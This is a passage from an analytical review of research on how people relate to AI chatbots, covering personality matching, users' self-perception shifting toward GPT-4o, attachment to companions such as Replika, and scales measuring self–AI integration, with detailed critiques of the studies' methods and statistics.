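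People may have liked the computer that became similar because it seemed to respond to them. A submissive user who receives orders in the first round and polite suggestions in the second might conclude that the computer had adapted to them. Everyone also filled in the questionnaire after the second round, when that computer had just been at its most agreeable, so timing could explain part of the result.

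### Later results point both ways

In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2025) review studies of matching voices, characters and chatbots to users. In an experiment by Nass and Lee, extraverted users preferred an extraverted computer voice, but the effect was weaker with text. Isbister and Nass then found that people tended to favour an on-screen character whose personality complemented their own rather than resembled it. People also preferred a character whose personality cues were consistent with one another.

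The chatbot studies also have mixed results. Shumanov and Johnson found that customers were more engaged and more willing to buy when a service chatbot's extraversion matched theirs. Gnewuch and colleagues found that people disclosed more to a chatbot that was as assertive or submissive as they were. But Spagnolli and colleagues found no significant benefit from matching a health assistant to its user's personality. Kuhail and colleagues matched an advice chatbot to its users on extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, and found an advantage mainly for extraversion.

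What people want the AI for may explain some of these differences. A user who loves long, rambling conversations might want a companion that suits that taste, but a tax assistant that is far more careful than they are. That is a reasonable guess, but researchers would need to predict in advance which tasks favour similarity and which favour complementarity. Otherwise, one idea or the other can explain any preference an experiment finds.

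People also like some traits in a partner whether or not they share them. Völkel and Kaya found that agreeable people particularly liked an agreeable chatbot, as similarity-attraction predicts, but most people disliked a disagreeable one, regardless of how agreeable they were. For such traits, comparing only matched and mismatched pairs can make a preference for the trait itself look like a preference for similarity.

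### Matching people with language models

The largest of these experiments is by Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*. They had 1,000 people in the UK talk with a version of GPT-5 for three to five minutes about a controversial topic, such as higher taxes on the rich or the value of space exploration. They instructed the model to be extraverted or introverted, and to argue for or against the proposal. They had already measured each person's extraversion and opinion, so they could see whether a match on either improved ratings.

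People found a model that agreed with their opinions more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive, and were more satisfied with it. The standardised coefficient for trust was 0.22 for a match in opinion and −0.07 for a match in personality, so people trusted a model with a similar personality very slightly less, if anything.

The personality result came from the introverted model, which introverts rated lower than extraverts did. People gave the extraverted model much the same ratings whatever their own personality. Eder and colleagues suggest that two quiet partners may struggle to keep a conversation going, and that people have become used to chatty assistants. Either explanation could be right, and neither requires people to care whether the model is like them.

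The introverted model was also an extreme case. When the models filled in a questionnaire with a five-point scale, the extraverted one scored 5.00 for extraversion every time and the introverted one averaged 1.27. A mildly introverted person who scored 2.6 would be closer to the introverted model, but might still find it much more withdrawn than they are. The experiment is good evidence against matching people with exaggerated versions of their own personality, but it doesn't show whether a subtler match would help.

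The opinion result is stronger, and people also rated models that agreed with them as more similar to themselves. But similarity may not explain the higher ratings. Someone who thinks space exploration is a waste of money will tend to be convinced by a model that argues for that view and so judge it competent, perhaps without considering whether it resembles them. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have the model agree with the user on one subject, then give advice on an unrelated one. Higher trust in that advice would be better evidence that similarity matters.

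Rahman and Desai tried to avoid extreme personalities. They gave each of 150 people one of three versions of a GPT-4o travel assistant, with all five personality traits set to low, medium or high, and had them use it to plan a day in New York. People rated the medium version above the low version on all six measures, including trust and likeability, and above the high version on perceived intelligence and likeability.

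They also calculated how well each person matched the assistant across all five traits at once:

match = 1 − (distance between the two profiles) / √80

The score is based on the Euclidean distance between the two trait profiles. Each of the five traits runs from 1 to 5, so the largest possible distance is √(5 × 4²) = √80, and the score runs from 0 for complete opposites to 1 for identical profiles. People with higher scores tended to rate the assistant more highly, and Rahman and Desai conclude that alignment improves how users see an assistant.

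The match score depends heavily on which assistant a person received. The medium assistant had a 3 on every trait, so its users could differ from it by at most 2 points on any trait and could not score below 0.5. Someone who rates themselves 3.5 on everything would score 0.875 with the medium assistant, 0.625 with the high one and 0.375 with the low one. People also liked the medium assistant best, so match scores and ratings would tend to rise together across the whole sample even if nobody cared about similarity. Only comparisons among people who used the same assistant can show whether a match matters.

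The assistant set low on every trait is a particular problem because it is, in effect, an anxious, careless and unfriendly travel agent. Few people want an agent like that, even if they are anxious and careless themselves.

Together, these experiments give the framework little support. An AI's personality clearly affects how people see it, and users like it more when it agrees with them. But there is no reliable evidence that users prefer an AI with a personality like theirs. When experiments do find this preference, the reason may be that the AI's manner suits the task.

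### When the user moves towards the AI

So far, the user's personality has been fixed and the AI has varied, but users could also become more like the AI. In Eder and colleagues' experiment, people's opinions shifted more after they talked to a model that disagreed with them, even though they found it less persuasive. An AI that seems unlike its users can apparently still change their opinions on a topic, and Li and colleagues asked whether it can also change how they see themselves.

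The idea comes from a 2024 study by Welker and colleagues, which found that after two people talk, their descriptions of their own personalities become more alike. One explanation is that people use themselves as a model for understanding others. Someone trying to work out what a cheerful partner is thinking may think of their own cheerful side, and then find it easier to see themselves as cheerful.

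Li and colleagues had 92 American adults rate themselves from 0 to 100 on 20 traits. Twelve were positive, such as "cheerful" and "loyal", and eight were negative, such as "cranky" and "stingy". The participants then chatted by text with GPT-4o, for nine minutes on average, and rated themselves again. The researchers randomly assigned half to personal topics, such as their most treasured memory, and half to impersonal ones, such as why cats are popular on the internet. They left the model's personality at its default. To measure it, they had GPT-4o rate itself on the same traits 100 times and averaged the results.

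They calculated the distance between each person and the model by adding up the gaps, with ratings expressed as fractions from 0 to 1. Among people who discussed personal topics, the average distance fell from 4.188 to 3.832. Spread over 20 traits, this is

(4.188 − 3.832) / 20 ≈ 0.018,

or 1.8 percentage points per trait. The average gap between a person and the model went from about 20.9 points to 19.2. With impersonal topics, the distance fell from 4.545 to 4.384, or 0.8 points per trait. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (*p* = 0.026).

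A shift of 1.8 points is small compared with how much people's answers varied anyway. Across both groups, self-ratings changed by an average of 7.8 points in either direction between the two questionnaires. Most of these changes cancelled out, leaving a net movement of about 1.3 points towards the AI. Few people could notice a change of less than two points in a hundred, so it isn't surprising that 72% of those who discussed personal topics said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves. Li and colleagues instead interpret this as a lack of awareness of the AI's influence.

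People who chatted for longer shifted more, although the correlation was modest (0.245) and the researchers did not assign how long each person chatted. People who enjoyed the chat may have both stayed longer and felt better about themselves afterwards.

### The AI's influence or a pleasant conversation

Everyone in the experiment chatted with an AI, so the results cannot show what would have happened without one. People might give slightly different answers the second time they fill in a questionnaire. They might also see themselves differently after nine minutes of thinking about a treasured memory, whether they described it to an AI, to a friend or in a diary.

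Li and colleagues reply that repeating the questionnaire can't explain people's shift towards the AI, because it should have affected both groups. They report a significant shift in the group with personal topics but none in the group with impersonal ones.

The reply is partly right. Because participants were randomly assigned, repeating the questionnaire is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups, which is about one point per trait. But the impersonal group's scores also shifted, by nearly half as much as the personal group's. That shift missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.279) only after a correction that seems to cover six comparisons, some of them irrelevant here. Without the correction, the published *t* of 2.019 gives a *p* of about 0.046. It is fairer to say that both groups' scores shifted, and the personal group's shifted more. Whatever caused the shared part of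 the shift did not depend on discussing personal matters.

The check also can't show that the AI's personality caused the extra point. The personal topics included what people were most grateful for and an accomplishment they were proud of. Discussing these topics could improve someone's opinion of themselves without any influence from the AI's personality.

GPT-4o described itself in largely positive terms, rating itself between 65 and 87 on the positive traits and no higher than 17 on any negative one. For most traits, anyone who came to think better of themselves would therefore also move closer to the AI. The average changes for all 92 people fit well with the explanation that they came to think better of themselves. Their ratings fell on all eight negative traits, by 3.8 points on average, and rose on eight of the twelve positive traits. Ratings for "cranky" and "hot-tempered" fell by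 about six points each, which might happen to anyone after a pleasant few minutes.

On four positive traits, people started out with higher average ratings than the AI, so the two explanations predict different changes. People's ratings should have fallen if they were becoming more like the AI, but risen if they were just thinking better of themselves.

| Trait | People before the chat | People after the chat | GPT-4o |
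|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 70.7 | 71.1 | 65.4 |
| Organised | 74.4 | 75.0 | 68.1 |
| Affectionate | 69.5 | 68.7 | 65.6 |
| Loyal | 85.3 | 83.3 | 81.4 |

Two traits rose on average and two fell. Most of the changes are tiny, and the averages combine both topic groups, so they do not favour either explanation. But with these results, most of the evidence for the AI's influence comes from traits that a better mood could change in the same way.

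Li and colleagues also considered whether the chatbot had simply told people what they were like. They searched 1,919 conversation turns for words from the trait list and found them in only 13, so direct comments on the 20 traits are an unlikely cause. The search does not rule out ordinary encouragement, because a chatbot can tell someone that looking after their sister must have taken real patience without using any word on the list.

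As further support, the researchers cite a correlation of 0.954 between people's average ratings of the chatbot's traits and the model's own ratings. This shows people could tell the chatbot was more loyal than stingy, but almost any polite partner would give a similar result because the list divides so neatly into good and bad traits.

A better experiment would vary the chatbot's personality. If people who talked to a disorganised but affectionate chatbot came to see themselves as less organised, a good mood could not explain the change. Li and colleagues recommend varying the AI's traits in future work. They also warn that someone could design an anxious or submissive AI to make users more anxious or submissive, but their experiment did not test this because it used only one, very agreeable, personality.

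### Are users becoming more alike?

If many people move towards the same AI, they should also move towards one another. Li and colleagues report that this happened in the group that discussed personal topics. They calculated the distance between every pair of people before and after the chat. The average distance, about 1.3 points per trait, fell from 5.319 to 5.065. The reported *t* statistic was 10, which would normally be very strong evidence.

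That figure is misleading because it treats the pairs as independent. Forty-six people form

46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035

pairs, and each person belongs to 45 of them. If one unusual person gives more typical answers the second time, 45 distances can shrink at once. The experiment has information from 46 people, not 1,035. As a rough guide, a standardised change of the same size in 46 independent observations would give a *t* of about 2.1, only just past the usual threshold. A proper analysis, which would resample people instead of pairs, could give a somewhat higher or lower figure.

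The researchers describe this test as comparing all 92 participants, but they ran it only on the 46 with personal topics. They did so because only that group showed a significant shift towards the AI, so they give no comparison with the impersonal group. The objections to the first result also apply here. A general rise in self-esteem could also make people's answers more alike, since someone who rates themselves 50 for selfishness has much more room to improve than someone who starts at 5.

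Li and colleagues measured people straight after the chat and did not follow up. They describe the change as a short-term shift, though they think it could persist and build up over repeated conversations, perhaps making millions of users more alike. The shifts cannot simply add up, because at 1.8 points per chat, a dozen chats would remove the average gap of 21 points. ChatGPT was already very popular when the study took place, so many participants had probably had more than a dozen conversations with a similar model, yet they still began the experiment about 21 points per trait away from it.

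## Attachment and continued use

A user can find Nora human-like, enjoy the company and share Nora's sense of humour, yet switch to a cheaper chatbot without regret. An attached user would find that much harder. Experiments show that a warm manner gets people to use a chatbot more, and one large trial suggests that it also makes them a little sadder when conversations end. In attachment theory, attachment means relying on someone for security, and researchers have hardly tested whether people rely on chatbots in this way.

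### What would show attachment

The psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain the tie between infants and their caregivers. In his account, a child keeps track of whether a protective adult is available. If danger, illness or separation makes the adult seem out of reach, the child cries or clings until it feels safe again.

Mary Ainsworth, who developed attachment theory with Bowlby, distinguished attachments from other affectionate bonds. Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads*, apply her criteria to machines. An affectionate bond lasts, matters emotionally and is with a partner whom nobody else can replace. The person wants to stay close to that partner and finds unwanted separation distressing. The bond is an attachment only if the partner also provides security, both as a *safe haven*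 to turn to when upset and as a *secure base* from which to try difficult things.

Each sign of attachment also has more ordinary explanations.

| Sign | What it might look like with Nora | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking closeness | The user wants to talk to Nora even when an equally good chatbot is open | Habit, boredom or notifications |
| Safe haven | After bad news, the user turns to Nora and calms down | Nora is the only one awake at three in the morning |
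| Secure base | The user dares to apply for a job because Nora will be there afterwards | Nora wrote a good application letter |
| Distress at loss | The user is upset when Nora disappears, and a good replacement does not help | The user has lost saved work or a useful tool |

Khan and Blagrove argue that time spent with a machine cannot show attachment. In an early study, infants did not reliably become attached to the person who did most of the feeding and changing. Researchers who study bonds in animals therefore give the animal a choice between a familiar partner and a stranger. Most chatbot experiments give each participant only one chatbot, so participants cannot show a preference for it over another.

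*Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Alessia Telari and colleagues in which 163 people chatted for eight minutes with one of three versions of a chatbot. People who chatted with a warm, empathetic version felt closer to it than people who chatted with a factual one. This is good evidence that a warm manner creates closeness, but feeling close is not enough to show attachment, and eight minutes is too short to show a lasting bond or what people would do in a crisis.

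According to Khan and Blagrove, the reviewers Mitchell and Jeon use a looser definition of attachment because the classic one would exclude most of the ties that people form with robots. Weaker ties are worth studying, but a researcher who calls them attachment can't assume that losing the robot will cause grief, as the classic theory would predict. Khan and Blagrove may set too strict a test for the lesser category that they call an "affective social bond". They want evidence that the partner affects the person's body, for example by reducing a physical stress response, which few people could provide for a friendship.

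### What the scales measure

Some questionnaires in this research ask about people's relationships with other people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* used a shortened Adult Attachment Scale, which covers comfort with closeness, confidence that others will be available and worry about being abandoned. The answers may help predict who will bond with a chatbot, but they cannot show whether anyone has formed such a bond.

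*Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) describes Yang and Oshio's scale of attachment to AI. Four items measure attachment anxiety ("I often want the AI to express intimacy and commitment to me"), and three measure avoidance ("I prefer to keep distance from the AI").

In research on human relationships, a secure person scores low on both anxiety and avoidance. When the relationship is with an AI, someone who doesn't care about the AI might also score low on both. A contented user who relies on a chatbot every evening could therefore get similar scores to someone who uses one twice a year to convert recipes. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* develops a separate scale for the bond itself, and its researchers expected people with stronger bonds to score higher on attachment anxiety. That expectation is reasonable if the anxiety items mainly measure how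 much a user wants from an AI, but in that case they measure insecurity poorly.

The measure that Yang and Oshio first borrowed from human research comes closer to testing whether one partner is special, because respondents report whose company they like most.

Other researchers measure something close to attachment. In *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness*, Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) used a scale of emotional intimacy with items such as "My AI companion completely accepts me as I am". A user could agree with that simply because the chatbot never criticises anyone. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked people each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. This is closer to Ainsworth's criterion of distress at separation, although the end of a chat is a very mild separation if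 the user can start another the next day.

In their review *Human-AI attachment*, Shu, Lai and He (2026) trace the variety of attachment measures to three research traditions. Researchers who treat AI like a possession ask how far it supports or belongs to the owner's self-concept. Those who treat it like a pet ask how far it replaces human company, and those who treat it like a person ask whether it is a safe haven and a secure base. Two studies that both report strong attachment may therefore have measured different things.

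### A proposed sequence of stages

Shu and colleagues define human–AI attachment as a one-way emotional bond that people form through direct interaction with an AI. They propose that it develops in three stages, which they illustrate with a socially anxious person who downloads a chatbot.

1. *Functional expectation*. The person expects the chatbot to meet a need, in this case to listen at any hour without judging.
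2. *Emotional evaluation*. The chatbot replies warmly and promptly, so the person feels accepted and the expectation is confirmed.
3. *Establishing representations*. After many such conversations, the person comes to see the chatbot as reliable and themselves as better able to express their needs. These beliefs then shape what they expect from the next AI they try.

The first stage, meeting a need, fits some people's accounts. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people with AI companions for *Large Language Lovers*, and none had set out to start a romance with an AI. Some began with job applications and others with creative writing. But nearly every reason for downloading an app, including loneliness, counts as meeting a need, so it is hard to imagine a user whose history would contradict this stage.

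The first two stages would also describe someone satisfied with a household appliance. Only the third is specific to attachment, and the review gives no way to tell when a user has reached it. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks direct empirical evidence. To test it, researchers would need to follow new users for months and check whether comfort-seeking and distress at separation appear only after expectations have been met.

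### Three weeks with Replika or word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, ran the 21-day trial that He and colleagues cite. They randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day either chatting with the companion app Replika about whatever they liked or playing the *New York Times* word games Wordle, Connections and the Mini Crossword.

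The games were a good control task because both groups typed on their own devices, had something new to do each day and saw comparable rewards and advertisements. Participants did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week and sent screenshots as proof. In all, 155 people finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games.

The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health (satisfaction with friendships, family relationships and community). They also gave similar ratings when asked whether their daily task had helped or harmed their social lives. With groups of this size, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if *d* was at least 0.45. Large average effects are therefore unlikely for people like these, but the trial could easily have missed a small benefit or harm.

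The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two (1.94 against 1.49). The difference disappeared by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano compared the groups on five measures at three points after the trial began, so two significant differences out of 15 are weak evidence, especially since both come from the same question.

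Participants were paid to use Replika and had not sought it out as a companion. The researchers had also asked them not to tell it anything sensitive. Someone who downloads the app after a divorce may respond quite differently.

### The part played by anthropomorphism

Within the Replika group, Guingrich and Graziano found that people who began with a stronger wish for social contact saw Replika as more human-like over the three weeks (a correlation of 0.40). People who saw it as more human-like reported larger effects on their social lives (0.52), usually for the better. In the mediation analysis, seeing Replika as human-like accounted for about 57% of the link between the wish for contact and the reported social impact.

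These results are correlations within one group and do not come from the randomised comparison. Guingrich and Graziano measured the wish for contact before people used Replika, so Replika cannot have caused it. But people who want more contact may also be more enthusiastic about new experiences, and so rate both Replika's human-likeness and its benefits more highly.

Path *b*, from anthropomorphism to reported social impact, was 0.31 in the control group, who had played word games, and 0.30 among people who had used Replika. Word games are unlikely to change people's friendships by seeming to have a mind, so a general tendency to give high ratings could explain both figures. The groups did differ on path *a*. The wish for contact predicted how human-like people found Replika (0.54) but not how human-like they found the games (0.08).

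Participants also judged "social impact" themselves, by saying whether they thought the task had helped or harmed their relationships. Anthropomorphism had no significant relationship with the separate measure of social health. The mediation result is therefore better evidence of which people believe a chatbot has affected their social life than of any actual effect.

Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group said whether they had continued using what they had been assigned. In the Replika group 22% had, compared with 62% in the word-game group. Few people would take the higher figure as evidence of attachment to word games, so a high rate of continued use does not show attachment to a chatbot either.

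### A warmer persona and more use

*AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on continued use. Agnes AI, a Singapore-based platform that answers questions and produces images, videos, slides and reports, randomly assigned 9,586 new users to one of two personas for 18 days in December 2025. The relational persona was warmer, more empathetic and more engaging, while the other was concise and neutral. Both used the same language model and had the same abilities, differing only in the written instructions given to the model.

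The relational persona increased the number of chat rounds (a user's message and the AI's response) by 24.2% and the number of sessions by 8.1%. A session ended after 30 minutes of user inactivity. Among sessions after the first, the number that opened with a social message rose by 49.4%, compared with 12.2% for those that opened with a task. Sessions that opened with a request for information did not increase significantly.

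The absolute changes were small because most people hardly used the service. The average user had 1.7 sessions in 18 days. In an alternative analysis, the relational persona added 0.134 sessions per user, or about one extra session for every seven or eight people. It raised the share of users with at least one later social session by only 1.2 percentage points. Use was also very uneven, so a fairly small number of frequent users could account for much of the 49.4%.

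A friendly chatbot may also change how people start a conversation. Someone who gets a warm welcome may say good morning before asking for a slide deck, and the researchers could have classified that as a social opening. But this cannot explain the whole result, because sessions that opened with a task also became more frequent.

Since assignment was random and the sample large, the experiment is strong evidence that a persona can increase use. It can't show attachment, because the researchers did not observe whether users sought comfort, preferred Agnes to another chatbot or minded losing it. More chat rounds may just mean that an engaging persona asks more questions and people answer them. Return visits are more informative, but users may come back because they enjoy the chats, without relying on Agnes to feel safe.

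The effect on the number of sessions grew from 3.4% in the first six days to 25.4% in the next six and 30.4% in the last. A developing bond could explain this, but so could neutral-persona users losing interest sooner. Meanwhile, the effect on total time spent fell from 9.3% to 2.6%. The researchers could have learned more by switching some users to the neutral persona at the end and asking whether they missed the old one.

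### Sadness when conversations end

Kirk and colleagues came closest to a randomised test of attachment itself. They gave each of 2,028 British adults one of five versions of a language model, ranging from one that was very warm and actively encouraged a relationship to one that was cold and formal. They made the versions with a *steering vector*, a mathematical adjustment inside the model that strengthens or weakens a trait. Participants talked with their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

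People who used a relationship-seeking version of the model felt sadder when conversations ended than people who used a relationship-avoiding one (by 6.0 points out of 100). They also felt better understood (10.3 points), relied on the model slightly more (2.7) and were slightly more comfortable telling it personal things (2.5). Moderately relationship-seeking versions had the strongest effects, so even a company that wants attached users may do worse by making its chatbot as affectionate as possible.

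Kirk and colleagues distinguish *liking* an experience from *wanting* to continue it. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations, however, rose by an average of 1.9 points a week. The researchers see this as an early sign that people can come to want a chatbot more while enjoying it less, as can happen with addictive activities.

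The overall difference in sadness is well supported, but the claim that attachment grows over time is less certain. Sadness rose with every version, including the cold ones, and mainly in the last week, when all participants were about to lose daily access and a familiar routine. The rise was steeper for the relationship-seeking versions, but this difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.045). The average sadness rating across all versions was above 40 out of 100, which seems high for real distress at losing a chatbot that was often designed to be distant. Many participants may have meant something milder, like the feeling at the end of a good television series.

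Other trials partly support the idea that regular emotional use builds a bond. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues in which people encouraged to use a chatbot for social and emotional purposes became more attached to it but not more dependent on it. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, people who spent longer with ChatGPT reported slightly more emotional dependence. But participants largely chose how long to talk, so dependence may have led to longer conversations rather than the reverse.

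### Who becomes attached

Ciriello and colleagues found that the link between loneliness and intimacy with an AI companion depends on how people relate to others. They surveyed 277 active users of AI companions, most of them from online communities devoted to Replika, and used a questionnaire about romantic partners to classify them as secure or insecure. Among insecure users, lonelier people reported more intimacy with their companion (a standardised coefficient of 0.248). Among secure users, lonelier people reported less (−0.169), but this result was not statistically significant on its own.

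The two groups probably differ, since the margins of error around their figures do not overlap. The association was strongest among avoidant users, who tend to keep partners at a distance. Ciriello and colleagues suggest that an AI offers these users intimacy without the risk of rejection or the demands of another person. This is plausible, but only about 28 people in the sample were avoidant.

It is also unclear how the researchers divided secure from insecure users. They say they split each scale at the median, which should put roughly half the sample on the high side, but in the published percentages only 27% were high in avoidance and 35% in anxiety. A different cutoff might have changed the result.

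Sampling from a Replika community could also produce such patterns. A person who isn't lonely has little reason to stay in the community unless the companion means a lot to them, whereas a lonely person might stay for the other members. The less lonely members could then report more intimacy with their companions even if loneliness doesn't affect how bonds form.

In the overall sample, age predicted intimacy more strongly than loneliness did (0.270 against 0.134), with older users reporting more of it. Yet in Kirk and colleagues' survey of British adults, younger people were more likely to have used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year. Older people may be less inclined to try it but more committed when they do. Most of those who had used AI this way chose general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used one designed for companionship, so surveys of Replika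 communities miss most people who turn to AI for companionship or support.

Shu and colleagues cite earlier robot studies with different results, in which secure people spent longer with a companion robot and trusted AI more, while avoidant people kept their distance. The findings need not conflict, because time spent and intimacy are different measures. An avoidant person might also dislike a robot that moves around the living room but be comfortable with an app they can close.

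Loneliness and a wish for contact can have different effects. In the 21-day trial, loneliness on the first day did not predict how human-like people found Replika, but their wish for contact did. Guingrich and Graziano cite research by Bartz and colleagues in which attachment anxiety predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did. Some people who have been lonely for years may have stopped looking for company, so loneliness alone could be a poor guide to who will bond with a chatbot.

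### Loving a chatbot without believing in it

In *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 people who used Replika or ChatGPT for more than three hours a week and interviewed 30 of them. On average, Replika users rated their love for the chatbot at 6.6 out of 10, compared with 2.4 for ChatGPT users. But Replika users rated the chatbot's personhood at 3.5 on a seven-point scale, below the midpoint.

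The researchers use the term *bounded personhood* to describe how users feel a deep bond with a chatbot but hold back from regarding it as a real person. One man described himself as married to his Replika and was expecting a virtual child with her, yet he called their world "make-believe" and missed holding hands. A woman was heartbroken when her Replika said it wanted a break from their relationship, but she then erased the conversation from its memory. One ChatGPT user doubted the chatbot was alive but thought deleting the app would feel like killing it.

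About half of the Replika users in the interviews thought that their companion had genuine human-like qualities, and 27% of those in the survey believed that some AI was already sentient. The interviews show that people can bond with a chatbot without believing it is a person, but they do not show whether such a belief affects the bond.

This complicates the chain of effects, because some users seem to skip anthropomorphism if it means a considered belief that a chatbot has a mind. They may not skip it if the term also covers a feeling that lasts only as long as the conversation. Many of Manoli and colleagues' interviewees said that conversations felt real at the time and that they doubted this only on reflection.

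Some users may have social reasons to play down their beliefs. Replika users reported more shame than ChatGPT users. Lee and colleagues wanted to ask AI companion communities how human-like people found their companions, but they removed these questions from the survey versions for two Reddit forums because of concerns about implying that AI is conscious. What members say about a companion's mind may therefore partly reflect what their community accepts.

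Some interviewees described something like a safe haven. A woman whose disability keeps her mostly at home valued her Replika because it was unlikely to reject her or walk away. Others said that their companion had given them more confidence with people, which is roughly what a secure base should do. Interviews like these are good for discovering that a chatbot can play such roles, but researchers would need to observe people under stress to show that it calms them more than another distraction would.

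### When companies change the AI

Distress at loss is difficult to study ethically because an experimenter would have to take away something people love. Companies sometimes do this when they change a product. Users do not choose when the change happens, so a sudden rise in distress right afterward is fairly good evidence that the change caused it.

In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that users described grief like that of losing a human partner, and that the moderators of a Reddit forum pinned suicide hotlines to the top of the page. Protests helped persuade the company to restore the feature for existing users. Users still had their companions, so part of the distress may have come from losing a sexual outlet or from feeling rejected by a partner who had suddenly changed.

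In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT with little warning, then temporarily brought the old model back after widespread complaints. Lee and colleagues studied 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community of more than 75,000 members. About a third of the discussion was about model changes or how to cope with them. Some members said their companion had been "lobotomized" or "censored", and others felt they had lost a safe space.

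The researchers also used an *interrupted time series*, which compares trends before and after a known date. The tone of the discussion had been growing more positive before GPT-5 and grew more negative afterwards, but it changed little when the model was released. Grief at a sudden loss would be more likely to cause a sharp drop followed by a recovery. The slow decline may have had other causes, such as new safety restrictions or hostile visitors.

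It may also come partly from how the researchers collected the posts. Between October and December 2025, they gathered the forum's highest-scoring posts and its newest ones, along with more from the same users. Older posts were therefore more likely to be popular, and popular posts may have been more cheerful than everyday conversation. The study had no comparison forum unaffected by the update.

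People's actions after the change are better evidence of attachment than the tone of their posts. Many tried to recover the same companion instead of accepting the new model's personality. They rewrote the companion's instructions, kept documents of shared memories or moved the companion to another company's chatbot. These efforts suggest that one particular companion mattered to them, as attachment requires, and that they were attached to a character and a shared history more than to GPT-4o. People also go to some trouble to restore a favourite old version of ordinary software, so the effort is stronger evidence of attachment when the user had also relied on the companion for comfort.

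People who speak up about such changes are unlikely to be typical users. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch in 2022, and the entire membership of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI would be less than 0.1% of that number. Of the 13 people Lee and colleagues interviewed, 11 were women, about half described past trauma, and eight mentioned without being asked that they were neurodivergent. The survey had only 43 usable responses.

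Even among these committed users, some welcomed GPT-5. One said their companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". Users who barely noticed the change had little reason to post about it, so distress was probably less common than the forum suggests. For some people, it could also have been worse than the forum shows, because interviewees said they preferred private groups where strangers would not mock them, and anyone who gave up on AI companions altogether may have left without posting about it.

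## Taking an AI into the self-concept

In self–AI integration, the last link in the chain, users come to see an AI as part of who they are. People can love a friend, and grieve when the friendship ends, without seeing the friend this way. Some users place an AI close to their sense of self, often without firmly believing that it has feelings. But most of the evidence comes from questionnaires, which don't reliably distinguish an AI that is part of the self from one that is just important in someone's life.

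### Possessions and partners

The idea draws on two older theories. In 1988, the consumer researcher Russell Belk argued that people treat their possessions as part of themselves, as an *extended self*. A violinist may feel this way about an instrument, and burglary victims often feel violated. Belk thought that people make an object part of the self by controlling it, creating it or getting to know it well. The object doesn't need human qualities. Nora only partly fits this account, because a user may know Nora well and have shaped its memories, but the company controls it.

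Arthur and Elaine Aron proposed *self-expansion* theory in 1986 as an account of love. They argued that people want to become capable of more, and that close relationships help because partners start to treat each other's resources, perspectives and identities as partly their own. Someone who marries an Italian speaker, for example, may feel that Italy is more accessible to them, even if they still can't speak the language.

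In a 1991 experiment, Arthur Aron and colleagues asked married people to decide quickly whether traits described them. People took longer when a trait was true of only one spouse, as if they had to work out whose trait it was. These response times are useful evidence because they don't rely on what people say about their marriage.

Researchers have since applied self-expansion theory to groups, nature, brands and technology. Arthur Aron and colleagues argue that almost anything can enter the self if it reliably helps a person reach their goals. In this broad form the theory is close to Belk's, and an AI could qualify as either a possession or a partner.

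### Measuring integration with circles

In 1992, Aron and colleagues introduced a one-question measure based on their theory. Respondents see seven pairs of circles, from nearly separate to nearly coinciding, and choose the pair that best describes their relationship with another person. The question takes seconds to answer, but researchers cannot tell from a single answer how much of the score is random error. It also measures closeness in general, and Kleinert and colleagues used similar circles for that purpose.

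He and colleagues added three more pictures, adapting a scale that measures people's connection with nature. They tested how ten people interpreted the pictures.

| Picture | What varies | What it brought to mind |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | how far the "me" and "AI" circles coincide | AI as part of the self |
| Distance | how far apart the circles are | intimacy with AI and how available it is |
| Centrality | whether AI is at the edge or the centre | AI at the core of the self |
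| Size | how large the AI circle is | AI's significance and influence |

He and colleagues took these interpretations as a sign that the scale works as intended. But something can be significant and available to a person without being part of their self. An accountant might draw the tax office as a very large circle without feeling that it is part of who they are. People are also instructed to describe their "relationship with AI", which adds to the problem.

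The researchers gave the scale to 195 Chinese university students and then to 513 Chinese employees. In both samples, people who chose a high option on one picture tended to choose high options on the others, so the four pictures seem to measure the same thing. Scores were also fairly stable when another 30 students and 30 employees completed the scale twice, two weeks apart, with correlations of 0.79 for the students and 0.83 for the employees.

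In a sample of employees, the four-picture scale failed a standard test of whether it measures something distinct from AI identity, or seeing one's use of AI as part of who one is. The two correlated at 0.81 after correction for measurement error, which means they shared about 66% of their variation. The dimension behind the four pictures explained only about 56% of the variation in the pictures themselves.

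It passed another test, in which an index of similarity came out at 0.65, below the usual limit of 0.85. However, that index normally comes close to the correlation corrected for measurement error. Correcting the published correlation of 0.68 with the two scales' reliabilities gives

0.68 / √(0.82 × 0.74) ≈ 0.87,

so the published 0.65 looks too low. A third test showed that the correlation was below 1, but two scales can pass that test and still measure nearly the same thing.

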